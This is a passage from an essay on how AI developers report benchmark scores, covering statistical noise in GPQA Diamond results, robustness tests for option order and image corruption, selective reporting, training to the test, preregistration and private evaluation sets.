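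Averaging repeated runs doesn't solve this problem. *Section 6*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores averaged over five trials. On GPQA Diamond, which has about 200 questions, Mythos Preview scored 94.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3%. The 0.2-point gap amounts to less than half a question, and the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.6 points.

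Anthropic checks for other threats to its scores. The contents list of an earlier card includes a section on decontamination, the search for test questions that leaked into the training data. None of the first 22 sections on capabilities has a title about option order or image quality, though the text may cover them under other headings.

Launch figures from OpenAI and Google have the same form. Buntz (2025) collected them for three developers, with one accuracy per model and benchmark, in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*. On GPQA Diamond, for example, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 92.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 91.9%. These figures are a selection, so they don't show what the developers' longer documents contain.

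Developers have less reason to report option-order scores as their headline tests move away from multiple choice. The results Hindustan Times reported in November 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 covered coding, business workflows, scientific research and robot control. A company that plans to use such a model to choose among fixed options, or to read poor-quality photographs, will probably have to run its own robustness test.

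### Selective reporting and training to the test

More scores give a developer more chances to find a flattering one. Suppose two models are equally good and a developer compares them on 20 independent scores, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant lead for the developer's model. The chance of at least one such lead is about 40%, compared with about 7% for three scores. The developer could also choose the severity levels, the classes or the consistency formula after seeing the results.

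Naming the main scores in advance removes most of this freedom. The international network's guide describes a strict form, preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and draft the report before setting up the model for testing. Publishing the full table helps less than it seems to, because readers can't tell whether the developer left out a condition it ran unless it also publishes the original list of conditions, preferably with a date that an outside party can confirm.

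Detailed results also show developers which image changes to train on. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding enlargement, distortion, flips and blur to the training data, all of which are in their benchmark. A model trained this way might become more robust in general, or it might learn to handle only the changes in the benchmark. Training on flips could even teach the model mistakes if developers mirror a picture but keep the old answer to a question about left and right.

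Multiple-choice questions are also easy to train on. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that, according to an executive at Scale AI, models overfit to widely distributed tests. Scale AI sells evaluation services and benefits from that view, but developers also take the risk seriously enough to check for leaked questions themselves.

One answer is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST started a program that tests vision-language models on private data, initially in quantum science, genomics and public safety. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that model providers receive their results, but the data isn't available for training. Secrecy is a problem for robustness tests in particular, because outsiders can't check whether a perturbation changed the right answer, as mirroring or reordering images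 sometimes does. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing the table with question numbers and class labels, along with a small sample of the questions.

Evaluators can also change the perturbations between tests by drawing new option orders, generating new irrelevant text and keeping a few kinds of corruption off the published list. If a model does well on the listed corruptions and badly on similar unlisted ones, its training probably covered only the list. All models in one comparison should get the same unlisted tests, or differences between the tests will look like differences between the models.
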